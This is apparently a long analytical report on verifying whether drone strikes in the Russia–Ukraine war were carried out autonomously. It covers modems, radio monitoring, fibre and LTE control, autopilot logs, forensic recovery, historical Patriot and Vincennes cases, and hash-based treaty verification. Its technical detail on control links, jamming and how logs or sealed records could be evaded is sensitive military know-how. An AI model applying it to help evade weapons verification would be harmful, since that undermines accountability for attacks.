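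Missing parts are harder to interpret. According to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Ukrainian air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 lacked antennas. But antennas can be hidden. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that Russian photographs of the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine uses, show antennas inside its wings. An examiner who wants to rule out a link should therefore look for signs that a radio could have been fitted, such as unused sockets, cut cables, empty mounting holes, and code that still expects a modem. An intact drone with none of these is much better evidence that there was no link than a burnt one with no visible antenna.

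A modem recovered from a drone can be misidentified. Zayakin and Ryan X (2026), in *China's drone modem pipeline*, examined one from a Gerbera, a cheap Russian drone that often serves as a decoy. The manufacturer confirmed that the model was the XK F-359, but Ukraine's War & Sanctions portal had listed it as the F-358, a separate but similar model. The error doesn't affect whether the drone had a link, but it could lead someone to take a frequency range from the wrong data sheet and search the wrong part of a radio recording.

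### Listening during the attack

A radio monitor sweeps a range of frequencies and records how much power arrives on each one, and when. Piloting a drone usually involves two signals, video from the drone and commands from the operator. A monitor near the target will pick up the video more easily, because the drone is overhead and the operator may be far beyond the horizon. A recorded video signal is therefore good evidence that somebody could have been watching, but the absence of recorded commands is only weak evidence that none were sent.

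Russian crews have made this kind of monitoring harder. UNITED24 Media's *A Mysterious Chinese Four-Antenna Device Keeps Appearing on Russia’s Front Line* describes a move from analogue to digital video. Anyone with a suitable receiver can watch ordinary analogue video, but someone who picks up an encrypted digital stream can establish only that the drone was transmitting, not what its operator saw. UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* reports that some Molniyas carry analogue video equipment alongside a digital modem to confuse Ukrainian jamming crews. A crew could detect and jam the analogue signal and record a success while the pilot was still flying the drone through the modem.

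The frequencies that drones use also change. Shahed attack drones had been using Chinese modems at 1300–1500 MHz, but *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (Haladei, 2025) quotes radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that newly captured ones used other bands. The Hornet's control signal reportedly blends in with civilian Wi-Fi traffic, and Russian military bloggers admit that their army's detectors don't cover all the frequencies it uses. So a report of "no signal" needs to state which bands the monitor covered, how far it was from the drone, and how sensitive it was.

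A link can also be very faint. Белый (2026), in *Пилотная погода*, describes a Russian system called MediaOneBox that carries commands and video over a connection of as little as 25 kilobits per second. The theoretical minimum strength of such a signal follows from Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the data rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. If a radio spread 25 kilobits per second over 1 MHz, S/N could in theory be as low as 2^0.025 − 1, so the signal would need only about 1.75% of the noise's power. Real equipment needs a stronger signal, but a receiver that knows the pattern of a transmission can often recover it where a monitor records only noise.

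Silence just before impact is normal even for a piloted drone, because the ground gets in the way. Over flat land, two antennas can reach each other directly up to a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and the heights h₁ and h₂ are in metres. A pilot 40 kilometres away with a 10-metre mast will lose direct contact when the drone drops below about 43 metres. Hills, trees and buildings usually break the link sooner. A monitor far from the target may lose the drone's signal for the same reason, even if an airborne relay is still passing it to the pilot.

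Radio silence is stronger evidence of autonomy when the monitor misses fewer piloted drones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous drone never transmits and that a monitor detects 70 per cent of piloted ones. The monitor is then certain to detect nothing if the drone is autonomous and has a 30 per cent chance of detecting nothing if it is piloted, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. This would raise a prior probability of autonomy of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. If the monitor covers fewer bands and detects only 30 per cent of piloted drones, the ratio falls to 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, and the probability rises to only 14 per cent.

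Jamming logs record when a jammer was transmitting and on which frequencies, but not whether any drone lost its link. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told a French broadcaster, in an article republished by Modern Ghana, that jammers work only on limited frequencies and within a limited area, and cannot run around the clock. A jammer also has to overpower the operator's signal at the drone's receiver. In open ground, the jamming power reaching the drone quadruples each time the distance between them halves, so a jammer mounted on a truck tends to succeed only when the drone is close, and by then the pilot may already have seen the truck and locked onto it. A log from a truck's own jammer is therefore poor evidence that the drone found the truck by itself.

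A lost link may also come back, so a gap in the signal midway through a flight does not show who was in control at the end. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Vyriy Adds Cruise Control to FPV Drones to Outsmart Russian Jamming* describes a function that keeps a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, on course during a brief loss of signal. The pilot can regain the picture on the far side of the jammed area and choose a target there.

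### Other explanations for a silent radio

A pilot who controls a drone through an optical fibre produces no radio signal. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries video to the pilot and commands back, and jamming can't interrupt it. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had trouble using machine learning in frontline drones in 2024 and early 2025, and expanded their use of fibre instead. An examiner would expect a fibre-controlled drone to have no antenna, but the fibre leaves physical traces: a spool or its housing on the drone, an optical converter connected to the electronics, and kilometres of cable along the flight path. Investigators should search for the cable soon, before fire, traffic or another strike destroys it. Bondar points out that the cable's weight reduces payload and endurance, so the distance from the nearest possible launch site can also help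 to rule out fibre control.

Control through a mobile network uses radio, but the drone's signal looks like that of any other device on the network. A monitor listening on the usual drone frequencies of 2.4 and 5 GHz would miss it. Khomenko's *Russia Now Controls FPV Drones via 4G to Evade Ukraine’s Jamming Systems* includes pictures, published by Beskrestnov in October 2025, of wreckage from FPV drones that Russian pilots had controlled in this way. TURDEF's *Russia Deploys LTE-Controlled FPV Drones in Ukraine* reports that a modified Molniya carries two of these drones into an area with stable mobile coverage and releases them 5 to 10 kilometres from the target.

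A mobile network keeps records of a drone's connection, which can include the SIM card and device used, the cells they connected to, when each session began and ended, and how much data went each way. The amount of data helps to distinguish tracking from piloting. A drone that sends 5 kilobits of position data per second uploads about 0.4 megabytes in ten minutes, while one that sends video at 1 megabit per second uploads 75 megabytes. Commands take little data, so their volume is less informative. The link may have been lost before the recorded end of a session, since a network may keep a session open for a while after the device goes silent.

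These records seldom identify the pilot. Beskrestnov complained, in remarks published by the Odessa Journal, that anyone could buy 3,000 Ukrainian SIM cards and send them to Russia. But an investigator doesn't need the pilot's name to establish that someone was receiving video when the target came into view. Mobile network shutdowns can also rule out a link over that network for as long as they last, although a drone might still have had another channel. After Ukraine's attack on five Russian airfields on 1 June 2025, Russian authorities cut mobile service more often in the affected regions.

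Mesh modems create a further problem because each one relays messages for the others, so the signal that reaches a drone may come from another drone. Zayakin and Ryan X describe attacks in which drones near the border connect to ground stations in Russia or Belarus and relay the signal to drones deep inside Ukraine, where operators can steer them by hand. A search for a ground transmitter near the target would find nothing. Investigators can look for a modem in the wreck and for transmissions from several drones in the same band on the radio recording. If Ukrainian forces shoot down the relay, the drones beyond it may lose their link at that moment, so the air defence record could show when the link was lost.

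Evidence of a satellite link includes heavier equipment on the drone and records held by the company that runs the service. According to Bondar, the Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version, reportedly used Starlink. The Russian military lost access to its Starlink terminals in February 2026, so Starlink control is a less likely explanation for later Russian attacks. However, Enea's researchers note that ordinary mobile modems are beginning to connect directly to satellites. In time, finding a modem far from any mobile mast may no longer be good evidence that the drone was out of contact.

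A drone flying to preset coordinates needs no link because a person chose its destination before launch. It should have a stored route whose last point lies at or near the impact, and some means of navigation, such as a satellite receiver or terrain images. It doesn't need target-recognition software. This explanation fits a strike on a building or a fuel tank very well, but it fits a strike on a moving truck only if the truck happened to be passing.

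An earlier target lock by the pilot is the easiest explanation to overlook, because the drone then follows a moving vehicle with no radio signal and nobody steering, as an autonomous one would. The length of the radio silence can help show whether such a lock was possible. The fifth version of NORDA's software let a pilot lock a target from 2,000 metres away, and a quadcopter flying at 70 miles per hour covers that distance in about 64 seconds. With that equipment, the pilot could have locked the target if the signal stopped 40 seconds before impact, but not if it stopped 20 minutes before.

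The limit differs greatly between weapons. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* says a Hornet's cameras can acquire a target at an average distance of 300 to 500 metres. The drone would fly the last 500 metres in about 18 seconds at its advertised cruising speed, or 9 seconds at 200 km/h, the speed at which it can strike. A one-minute silence on the link would be consistent with a human having locked the target if the drone used NORDA's module, but hard to reconcile with a human lock if it was a Hornet. NORDA's earliest version reached only 400 metres, so an investigator needs to know the software version as well as the make.

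### The order of lock and link loss

These explanations matter because a broken link has a quite different meaning before and after somebody chooses the target.

| Order of events | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A person locks the target, then the link fails | The machine only completed the attack |
| The link fails, then the target first comes into view | No person could have chosen that object in flight |
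| The link fails at an unknown time | Nothing about who chose the target |
| The link works until impact | A person could have chosen the target, but software may have done so |

The Borysivka attack is a clear example of a person locking the target before the link failed. The New York Times reports that a pilot and his navigator compared the camera image with a map, agreed on a building, and locked it as the target of their Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot then flipped a switch to hand control to the software. The link failed during the descent, and the drone hit the building with nobody steering it.

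A better-known Bumblebee test, from January 2025, is much harder to classify. The only published account is one sentence in The New York Times, which reports a test pilot's statement that a Bumblebee, attacking autonomously, had halted a moving Russian supply truck behind the front. The sentence omits when the drone locked onto the truck and whether the link failed. Elsewhere, the same article reports that a person must designate a Bumblebee's target before an attack. The software draws green squares around possible targets, often before the pilot has noticed them, but the pilot still chooses. Most likely, therefore, a person selected the truck and the drone flew the last stretch by itself. The test is weak evidence of an autonomous engagement because the pilot didn't describe how the target was selected.

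Russian analysts made a similar leap. After examining a downed Bumblebee in the spring of 2025, a drone manufacturer near Moscow reported that it could operate "in total radio silence" and without a human pilot. A sales pamphlet for the drone attributes its resistance to jamming partly to spare communication channels and a radio that hops between frequencies. Pilots can also fly it over the internet, as the crew did at Borysivka. When Russian soldiers couldn't interrupt a Bumblebee's link, the drone may well have still been connected to a pilot in a way they couldn't detect.

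The case for autonomy is much stronger if the link fails before the target comes into view. Even then, someone may have chosen the target before launch and stored its picture or position, or the link may have come back without anyone recording it. X-Drone's founder said the company's drones could hunt on their own when communications fail. The New York Times could not establish whether that was already happening.

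An awkward intermediate case arises when the pilot sees a truck, intends to attack it, and loses the link before locking it. If the software then locks the same truck, its choice matches the pilot's, but the software still selected the target because the drone never received the pilot's choice. If a second truck had been in view, the software could easily have locked that one instead.

A human lock also does not guarantee that the drone hits what the person chose. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The debris was not the target a person had chosen. To classify an attack as one that the machine only completed, investigators have to show that the drone hit the object the person had locked onto.

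Official statements often leave unclear whether a target was selected before or after the link was lost. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that the drones in the June 2025 airfield attack used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. "Find" could mean that the software picked an aircraft no pilot had seen, kept track of one the pilot had already marked, or located a type of aircraft that planners had assigned before launch.

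To determine whether the lock came before the link loss, investigators need at least one time for each, and these often come from different clocks. If the pilot's recording is ten seconds ahead of the radio monitor, a lock made just before the link failed can appear to have come after it. A quadcopter flying at 70 miles per hour covers more than 300 metres in that time. Investigators can correct for the difference between the clocks if both records contain the same event, such as the explosion. Records from the operator's side are the most direct source for the link loss. For instance, an annex published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) maps where a surveillance drone was when contact with it broke off.

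### The V2U's modem

The Russian V2U shows that a claim of autonomy can depend heavily on one small part, which can change quickly. Calibre Defence found some indications that the drone had been in use since February 2025. Beskrestnov began writing about it in May, and on 16 May he estimated that Russian crews were launching 30 to 50 a day in three areas of the front.

On 9 June 2025 the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine called autonomous search and selection of targets the V2U drone's key feature. The same publication, as Hubina reported, described a Microdrive modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which let a pilot fly the drone through its camera. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) also mentions this manual control. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, however,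 said that the drone could navigate and attack "without any connection to a human operator". That may have been true of the drone's capabilities, but it could not safely be assumed of any particular attack, since the V2Us that specialists had examined did have such a connection.

Beskrestnov later announced that at least three V2Us had been found with no modem. In Mezha Media's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, he explains that earlier V2Us had carried the modem on top, under a cover, and that the new version had no communication channel of any kind. Bondar dates the V2Us with LTE modems to June and July 2025, and those without to October and November. Beskrestnov's announcement came between these two periods, so the accounts need not conflict. An archived copy of the Mezha Media article dates from 25 September, and the article refers back to a reconnaissance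 version of the V2U that dev.ua's *Russian AI drone V2U gets new version* reported in mid-August.

The two accounts are consistent if Beskrestnov was describing the first V2Us without a modem and Bondar was dating later ones. In that case, Russia had begun to build or launch V2Us without modems by September 2025, and Bondar's examples only begin in October. Neither source gives the number of V2Us examined in each month, so Russia may have used both versions during the same period for some time. Three drones are also a small sample, since crews were launching dozens of V2Us every day in May.

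The missing modem considerably strengthened the claim of autonomy. When V2Us carried one, the evidence supported the claim that the weapon could select targets, but a pilot could still have directed any given strike. If a V2U has no receiver at all, a pilot cannot have controlled it during the strike. The target could still have been chosen before launch, the drone could have crashed by accident, or the software could have selected the target. Beskrestnov's conclusion that the drone "attacks the target autonomously" therefore goes beyond what the missing part can show.

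Reports of V2Us without modems can't strengthen claims about earlier attacks. The best-known V2U incident, a group attack in May 2025, took place before the first such report. Bondar's summary mentions the missing communication components without giving dates, so a reader could think the V2U never had them.

On 26 February 2026, Beskrestnov reported a V2U that had a modem again, this time a Chinese mesh modem, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems Into V2U Strike Drones*. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* gives the modem's frequency range as 1600–1800 MHz and explains that a mesh network carries real-time control. Bondar's report, published in April, describes the removal of the LTE modem as "a clear transition toward fully autonomous operation" but does not mention the mesh modem. One example doesn't show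 that every V2U regained a link, but investigators can no longer tell from the model alone whether a person could have intervened. For any strike since then, they need to search the wreck of the drone involved for a modem, which may not be where the old one was.

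## Mode logs and other records of the decision

An examiner needs a record of the flight to tell whether anyone steered the drone, since a modem in the wreck shows only that someone could have. The obvious record is the mode log, a time-stamped record of which mode was active. Military manufacturers seldom publish their log formats, but ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source autopilots used in both hobby and military drones, document theirs field by field. Their documentation gives a fair idea of what an examiner might find.

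### What an autopilot's log contains

ArduPilot is an autopilot, the program that runs on the flight controller. It logs each mode change with the time in microseconds since start-up, the new mode and a code for the reason. ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages* lists 56 reason codes. Code 1 means a command from the pilot's radio, code 2 a command from the ground station, code 3 a lost radio signal and code 32 a script running on the drone. Other entries record the pilot's inputs, the commands the autopilot carried out and the state of the link.

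| Entry | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mode change | Time, new mode, reason | Whether anyone had already chosen a target |
| Control inputs | Stick and switch positions on 16 channels, and which channels another program is overriding | What the pilot was steering towards |
| Executed command | The command, its settings, the sender's identity number and the result | Who or what was using that number |
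| Link failure | When the radio or ground-station failsafe began and ended | Whether a separate video link still worked |
| Guided-mode target | The position or velocity that the drone is trying to reach | Why it is going there |

An examiner can easily misread several of these. Onboard computers often communicate with the flight controller in MAVLink, the message format that ground stations also use, so code 2 may mean that a computer inside the drone asked for the new mode. The sender's identity number helps to tell them apart, but each sender sets its own number, and a developer can give an onboard computer the one that normally belongs to the ground station. Stick movements are also ambiguous, because software can feed the autopilot artificial stick positions. An examiner who overlooks the list of overridden channels may mistake a program's input for a pilot's. The "target" in the last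 row is a point in space, which might be the position of a truck but in most flights is just the next place to go.

PX4's *VehicleStatus (UORB message)* records both the active mode and the mode the user selected, which can differ when a failsafe has taken over. ArduPilot's mode entry doesn't make this distinction. If the two modes differ in the last minute of a flight, the drone was not in the mode its operator had asked for. The same record includes the time the active mode began and a count of how often the ground station's connection failed. PX4's *VehicleControlMode (UORB message)* adds separate flags for manual input, the onboard autopilot and "offboard" control. Here "offboard" means outside the flight controller, so the computer may be only a few centimetres away in the same airframe. A reader could well mistake the flag for proof of a remote human pilot.

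Logs can also record a link failure late. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* describes a radio error in older Copter entries that appears only after two seconds without an update from the receiver. A drone diving at 200 km/h covers about 110 metres in that time. If the log puts the link failure one second after the target lock, the link may have failed first, and that order determines whether a person could have made the choice.

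The log can also help examiners determine whether the software they recovered is the software that ran during the flight, which the recovered software alone does not show. ArduPilot logs its exact software version and settings. PX4's *ULog File Format* provides for logging the same information, and for a new entry whenever a setting changes in flight. These records identify the autopilot's software, but not necessarily the software on any other onboard computer.

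### When another computer selects the target

On a drone with a Jetson or similar module, target-selection software usually runs on the module, so the flight controller's log may reflect the choice of target only through its consequences. The two invented flights below leave the same flight-controller log.

| Seconds before impact | Flight controller, both flights | Onboard computer, first flight | Onboard computer, second flight |
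|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Radio link working | Detects three trucks | Detects three trucks |
| 31 | No new entry | Receives the operator's mark on the middle truck | Applies its rule and picks the middle truck |
| 30 | Mode changes to guided | Starts tracking and steering | Starts tracking and steering |
| 12 | Radio failsafe begins | Continues | Continues |
| 0 | Log ends | Log ends | Log ends |

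A person selected the target on the first flight, and the weapon selected it on the second. On both flights, the flight controller's log would show the drone entering guided mode 30 seconds before impact with a working link, so an analyst who had only that log might argue for either conclusion. The entry at 31 seconds would settle the question, but it exists only if the developer of the onboard software decided to save it.

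To settle who selected the target, the onboard computer's log would need these entries:

- each detection, with its target class, its score and the camera frame, including the objects that the software did not pick;
- the object selected, and the rule or instruction that selected it;
- the source of the target lock, which could be a message from the operator's console, a stored picture or the detector itself;
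- any request for confirmation, the image that the operator saw, and the answer;
- any later change of target, override or abort, and the last frames before impact.

A logged answer to a confirmation request may not have come from a person, because a developer may have programmed the drone to treat silence as consent. If the software waits five seconds and then proceeds, the log might contain the word "approved" although nobody touched a button. The last frames matter because the drone can strike a different object from the one it locked onto, as the Lancet did when it turned away from an armoured vehicle and hit debris.

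Keeping such a log is not technically difficult. PX4's log format lets an onboard computer tag each text entry with the process that produced it, so a developer could give the detector, the tracker and the operator's messages separate tags. But a developer has little reason to keep such a log for a drone that won't come back, except during testing. Test versions may therefore have better logs than the versions crews use in combat.

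If both logs survive, the examiner has to put them on one timeline. Each computer typically counts from its own start-up, and the two may have started minutes apart. MAVLink's *Time Synchronization Protocol v2* describes how they can estimate the difference in flight. One computer sends a message with its own time, t₀. The other replies with its time, t₁, and the reply arrives when the first clock reads t₂. If the message takes equally long in both directions, the difference between the clocks is

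offset = t₁ − (t₀ + t₂) / 2

Suppose the flight controller sends a message at 100.000 seconds, the module replies with its own clock reading of 460.013, and the reply arrives at 100.020. The offset is 460.013 − 100.010, or 360.003 seconds, and unequal delays in the two directions can make it wrong by at most 10 milliseconds, half the round trip. A lock that the module logged at 491.100 seconds therefore happened at 131.097 on the flight controller's clock. If the controller logged the link failure at 131.400, the lock happened 0.3 seconds before the failure.

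Autopilots can save the result of this exchange. PX4's *TimesyncStatus (UORB message)* includes the raw and smoothed offsets. ArduPilot's *Clock/Time Synchronisation* recommends ten exchanges a second in its sample configuration, and notes that the flight controller takes its calendar time from satellite navigation by default. A drone built to fly under jamming may never receive that time, which makes its log harder to compare with recordings from a radio monitor or a security camera on the ground.

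Without synchronisation, the examiner again needs an event that appears in both records. In *Timestamp Syncronization with Offboard Control*, a thread on the PX4 forum, a Jetson user describes lining up the two sets of data using a deliberate motion. A sharp turn during an attack could serve the same purpose, because the flight controller logs the rotation at the same moment as the camera image swings.

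### Getting the log out of the wreck

Logs can survive an explosion that destroys the airframe. They are usually stored on a memory card or a flash chip, which keeps its contents without power, and a specialist can sometimes read the chip even after its circuit board has broken. The last entries are the most likely to be lost, because autopilots collect data in a temporary buffer before writing it to the card. Parsers for PX4's log format have to handle a file that stops in the middle of an entry, and they discard only the unfinished part. If an operator or a program locked onto the target 30 seconds before impact, losing the final second of the log would hardly matter.

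Volatile memory, which loses its contents soon after the power fails, is a bigger problem. It may hold the only copy of the camera frames that the detector was working on, the list of candidate objects and perhaps the key to an encrypted drive. Without the key, an examiner could recover an intact card full of encrypted data and be unable to read it. Kallenborn (2025) also warns in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that sophisticated military drones may have self-destruct functions, and that investigators lack the reference copies of software and components that exist for many commercial models.

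A log can also be missing for ordinary reasons. ArduPilot lets users switch off logging or limit what the autopilot saves. Some boards have only about 16 megabytes of flash memory. When it fills up, the autopilot overwrites the oldest file, but if there is only one file, it stops logging. At an assumed 20 kilobytes per second, the memory would fill in about 13 minutes, so a loitering munition that searched for half an hour before attacking could have a complete log of its launch but no record of its attack. Shorter gaps are easier to notice because ArduPilot counts the entries it failed to write and PX4 records the length of each dropout.

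The operator may have another copy of the log, since ArduPilot can send it over the telemetry link during the flight. That copy would survive the explosion, but it ends when the link is lost. If the drone starts hunting on its own only after link loss, the copy won't cover that part of the flight.

Switching on a recovered drone can destroy evidence in its logs. *DROP (DRone Open source Parser) your drone* (Clark, Meffert, Baggili and Breitinger, 2017) reports that powering up a DJI Phantom III, a commercial quadcopter, created a new log file and could delete older ones if the storage was full. The paper recommends taking the drone apart and removing the memory card. By default, ArduPilot also deletes old logs during start-up if the card has less than 500 megabytes free.

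The usual precautions are to photograph the drone where it lies, record everyone who handles it, copy the memory without starting the drone, and work only on the copy. The record of who handled the drone, called the chain of custody, matters more than usual because the people who recover the drone are often on the side it attacked. An ordinary ULog file has no signature to prove which drone wrote it, so someone with time and skill could edit or fabricate one. But a forger would have to produce thousands of motion readings that fit the known flight, the wind and the place of impact. Outside experts would have much better reason to trust a copy they received within hours than one they received after it had spent months in a ministry.

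### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In two older cases, neither involving a drone, investigators had an intact weapon system and a crew they could question, which drone investigators usually lack. Both cases show how records and testimony can differ.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several of them remembered it descending towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation (1988) compared their statements with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system and found that the airliner had been climbing since take-off. An operator also remembered a military identification code, but the recordings showed that the aircraft had been transmitting a civilian one. Information from another American ship,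 USS Sides, supported the recordings.

Fogarty's report suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role, as crew members fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people in one dark room hearing the same reports over their headsets are not independent witnesses. The same applies to a drone pilot and navigator who both recall locking onto a truck before the picture vanished. They may be right, but if the console saved the time of the lock, an investigator should rely on that record.

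The Aegis tapes showed what the radar measured but not why the crew believed something else, so Fogarty needed the interviews to learn that. Nobody had to ask whether a machine had chosen the target, because the captain had authorised the launch.

That question is harder to answer for the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to act before the system fires at an aircraft or missile, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the programmed criteria for such missiles were very broad. The aircraft didn't answer the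 battery's identification signal. The Patriot crew fired after having about a minute to decide.

This was not an autonomous engagement, because people decided to fire after the machine classified the target. The ministry's summary lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the contributing factors, but it meant that the battery was working without its full communications equipment and therefore without the wider picture of the airspace. Someone searching the document for that word could wrongly conclude that the battery fired on its own.

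The second case, on 2 April, is closer to an autonomous engagement. A Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, says in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode when a headquarters ordered it to bring its launchers to readiness. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired, although nobody had ordered it to. A log of that engagement would show a human command seconds before the launch. A reader would need to know the mode, and what the command meant in that mode, to see that the command was not a decision to attack.

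John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, attributes them largely to how the army trained and employed its crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that operators had come to trust the automation without understanding well enough where it fails. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly concluded in its 2005 report on the system's performance that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had taught crews to trust the software. A mode log can't show such trust, because the entry would be the same whether the operator had weighed the evidence or simply followed the display.

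### Proposals for sealed records

The Vincennes investigation worked because the US Navy kept the tapes and chose to examine them. A foreign investigator can't count on a country to do either. Several researchers have therefore proposed that countries agree in advance to keep records that outsiders could later check.

The most detailed proposal is in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann 2013), by two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots. Gubrud and Altmann note that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one may take no more than a software switch. Inspectors could hardly prove that no such switch exists, and armies would not let them read all the code. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore ask a country to prove that a person was in control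 of a particular attack, rather than that its weapons can't attack autonomously.

The operator's console would save the video and data the operator saw, the commands the console received, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also save codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, possibly from physical keys required to operate the weapon. The data from just before and during the selection and firing commands would form the main record of the engagement, and the country that used the weapon would keep it.

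The country hands over only a hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from a file. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of SHA-256, a common hash function that reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. An inspector who holds the hash of a record can't read the record, but can check later whether the country has altered it.

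In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, a sealed device at the console stores each hash with the time of the firing command. They call it a "glass box" because its design, unlike a black box's, would be public. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes on periodic visits. A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired, and would receive the console's hash over the operator link immediately afterwards. If the console's time precedes the weapon's, the command could have caused the shot. Finding the console's hash on the weapon shows that the two were in contact.

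The full record would stay secret unless a suspicious attack led to an inquiry. The treaty organisation would then ask the country for the file, calculate its hash and compare it with the hash on record. A follow-up post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014), also suggested a quota of random checks, so that not every request would be an accusation.

This design suits a large drone that fires a missile and flies home, but a loitering munition destroys its glass box when it attacks. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) therefore proposes that such a weapon send its data beforehand to the control station, where a device would calculate and store both hashes. Under his proposal, the country would hand over the full record when it no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps after months but probably not much more than a year.

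The change makes the scheme depend on the operator link, but the scheme can still provide evidence when the link breaks. If a person locks onto a truck and jamming then breaks the link, the console has already recorded the lock and misses only the last seconds. If the link breaks before anyone has chosen a target, the console's record ends there, and it would be the same whether the drone then crashed in a field or found a truck by itself. But an investigator who also found the drone's wreck in the remains of a truck would have strong evidence that no person had selected that truck during the flight. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for weapons of this sort still need to be worked out.

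Mittelsteadt proposes verifying a weapon's software instead of its individual attacks. Engineers would divide the weapon into closed parts, which inspectors never see, and open "verification zones" around functions such as weapon release. Inspectors would trace where the commands entering an open zone come from. If the commands could come from a closed part, inspectors would have to assume that AI might be giving them. After the inspection, they would keep a hash of the approved code and check it against the weapon's code on later visits, or a device on the weapon could periodically transmit a new hash.

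For a disputed attack, a matching hash has the same limits as recovered code. It could rule out an autonomous engagement only if the approved code did not let the detector trigger a dive without an operator's command, and if the weapon was running that code during the attack. Inspectors would also struggle to keep up with the pace of the war in Ukraine, because each retrained recognition model has a new hash and, if the model is inside an open zone, they would have to approve it again.

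Kallenborn's proposal relies least on the attacker's goodwill, because investigators don't need permission to pick up a wreck. They would collect downed drones, extract any surviving flight logs, images and video, and combine them with intercepted orders, military doctrine and public statements. But the explosion may have destroyed the records, encryption may make them unreadable, and the attacker may keep other evidence secret.

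### Objections to the proposals

The hash schemes handle secrecy better than they handle the other objections. A stolen database of hashes would reveal only the times of attacks and meaningless characters. But when the treaty organisation asks for a full record, that record shows how well the camera sees, how quickly the crew works and what it looks for. Altmann's delay helps, though a camera may stay in service for longer than a year. The delay would also make the families of the dead, and any court or newspaper, wait for an answer. They might then get only the treaty organisation's verdict, since the country need not publish the record.

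Cost is a lesser problem. Altmann considers the added expense negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons, which is surely right for data storage. A one-minute video at 1 megabit per second takes 7.5 megabytes, so videos of a million attacks would take about 7.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. But the expense of a registered, tamper-proof device that inspectors visit regularly is not negligible for a drone that costs $300, like the original Molniya. Keeping the device at the control station, as Altmann suggests for these weapons, avoids most of that expense.

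A dishonest record is a more serious worry. A hash shows that nobody has changed a file since the device sealed it, but not whether the file was true at the time. A country could seat a soldier at a console to click on whatever truck the software had already chosen, using a button connected to nothing. The video of the soldier's hands would be genuine. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command was the act of a particular person. The order of the time stamps doesn't remove the doubt, because a command that comes before a shot may have ordered something else, as with the Patriot launchers. To expose a dummy button, inspectors would need to test the console and the weapon together to see what the click does.

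Missing records are even harder to deal with. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a paper on investigating AI agents that cause harm in areas such as finance, states that tamper-evident logging "proves integrity, never completeness". The hash can show that every file in the archive is unaltered even if the file on the disputed strike was never there. The paper also stresses that the suspects produce the record, which is equally true of an army logging its own attacks.

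Random checks of the records can't detect autonomous attacks made with the recorder switched off. If 1 per cent of recorded attacks were autonomous, and examining the record always revealed it, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n records would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 records and 95 per cent for 300. But if the army switched the recorder off for every autonomous attack, the chance would be zero however many records the inspectors examined, because the sample would include only recorded attacks.

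Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering the entries in sequence and linking them, so that each new hash also covers the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, record n)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of the nth entry. Removing entry 57 leaves a visible gap between 56 and 58, and renumbering the later entries would change all their hashes. Those changes can be detected only if someone other than the army already holds some of the later hashes. An army that hands over its hashes once a year could rewrite the whole year's entries first, unless the recorder itself prevents it, so frequent transmission is safer than periodic visits. The entry numbers cover only attacks that pass through the recorder, so launching a drone from an unregistered console leaves no gap.

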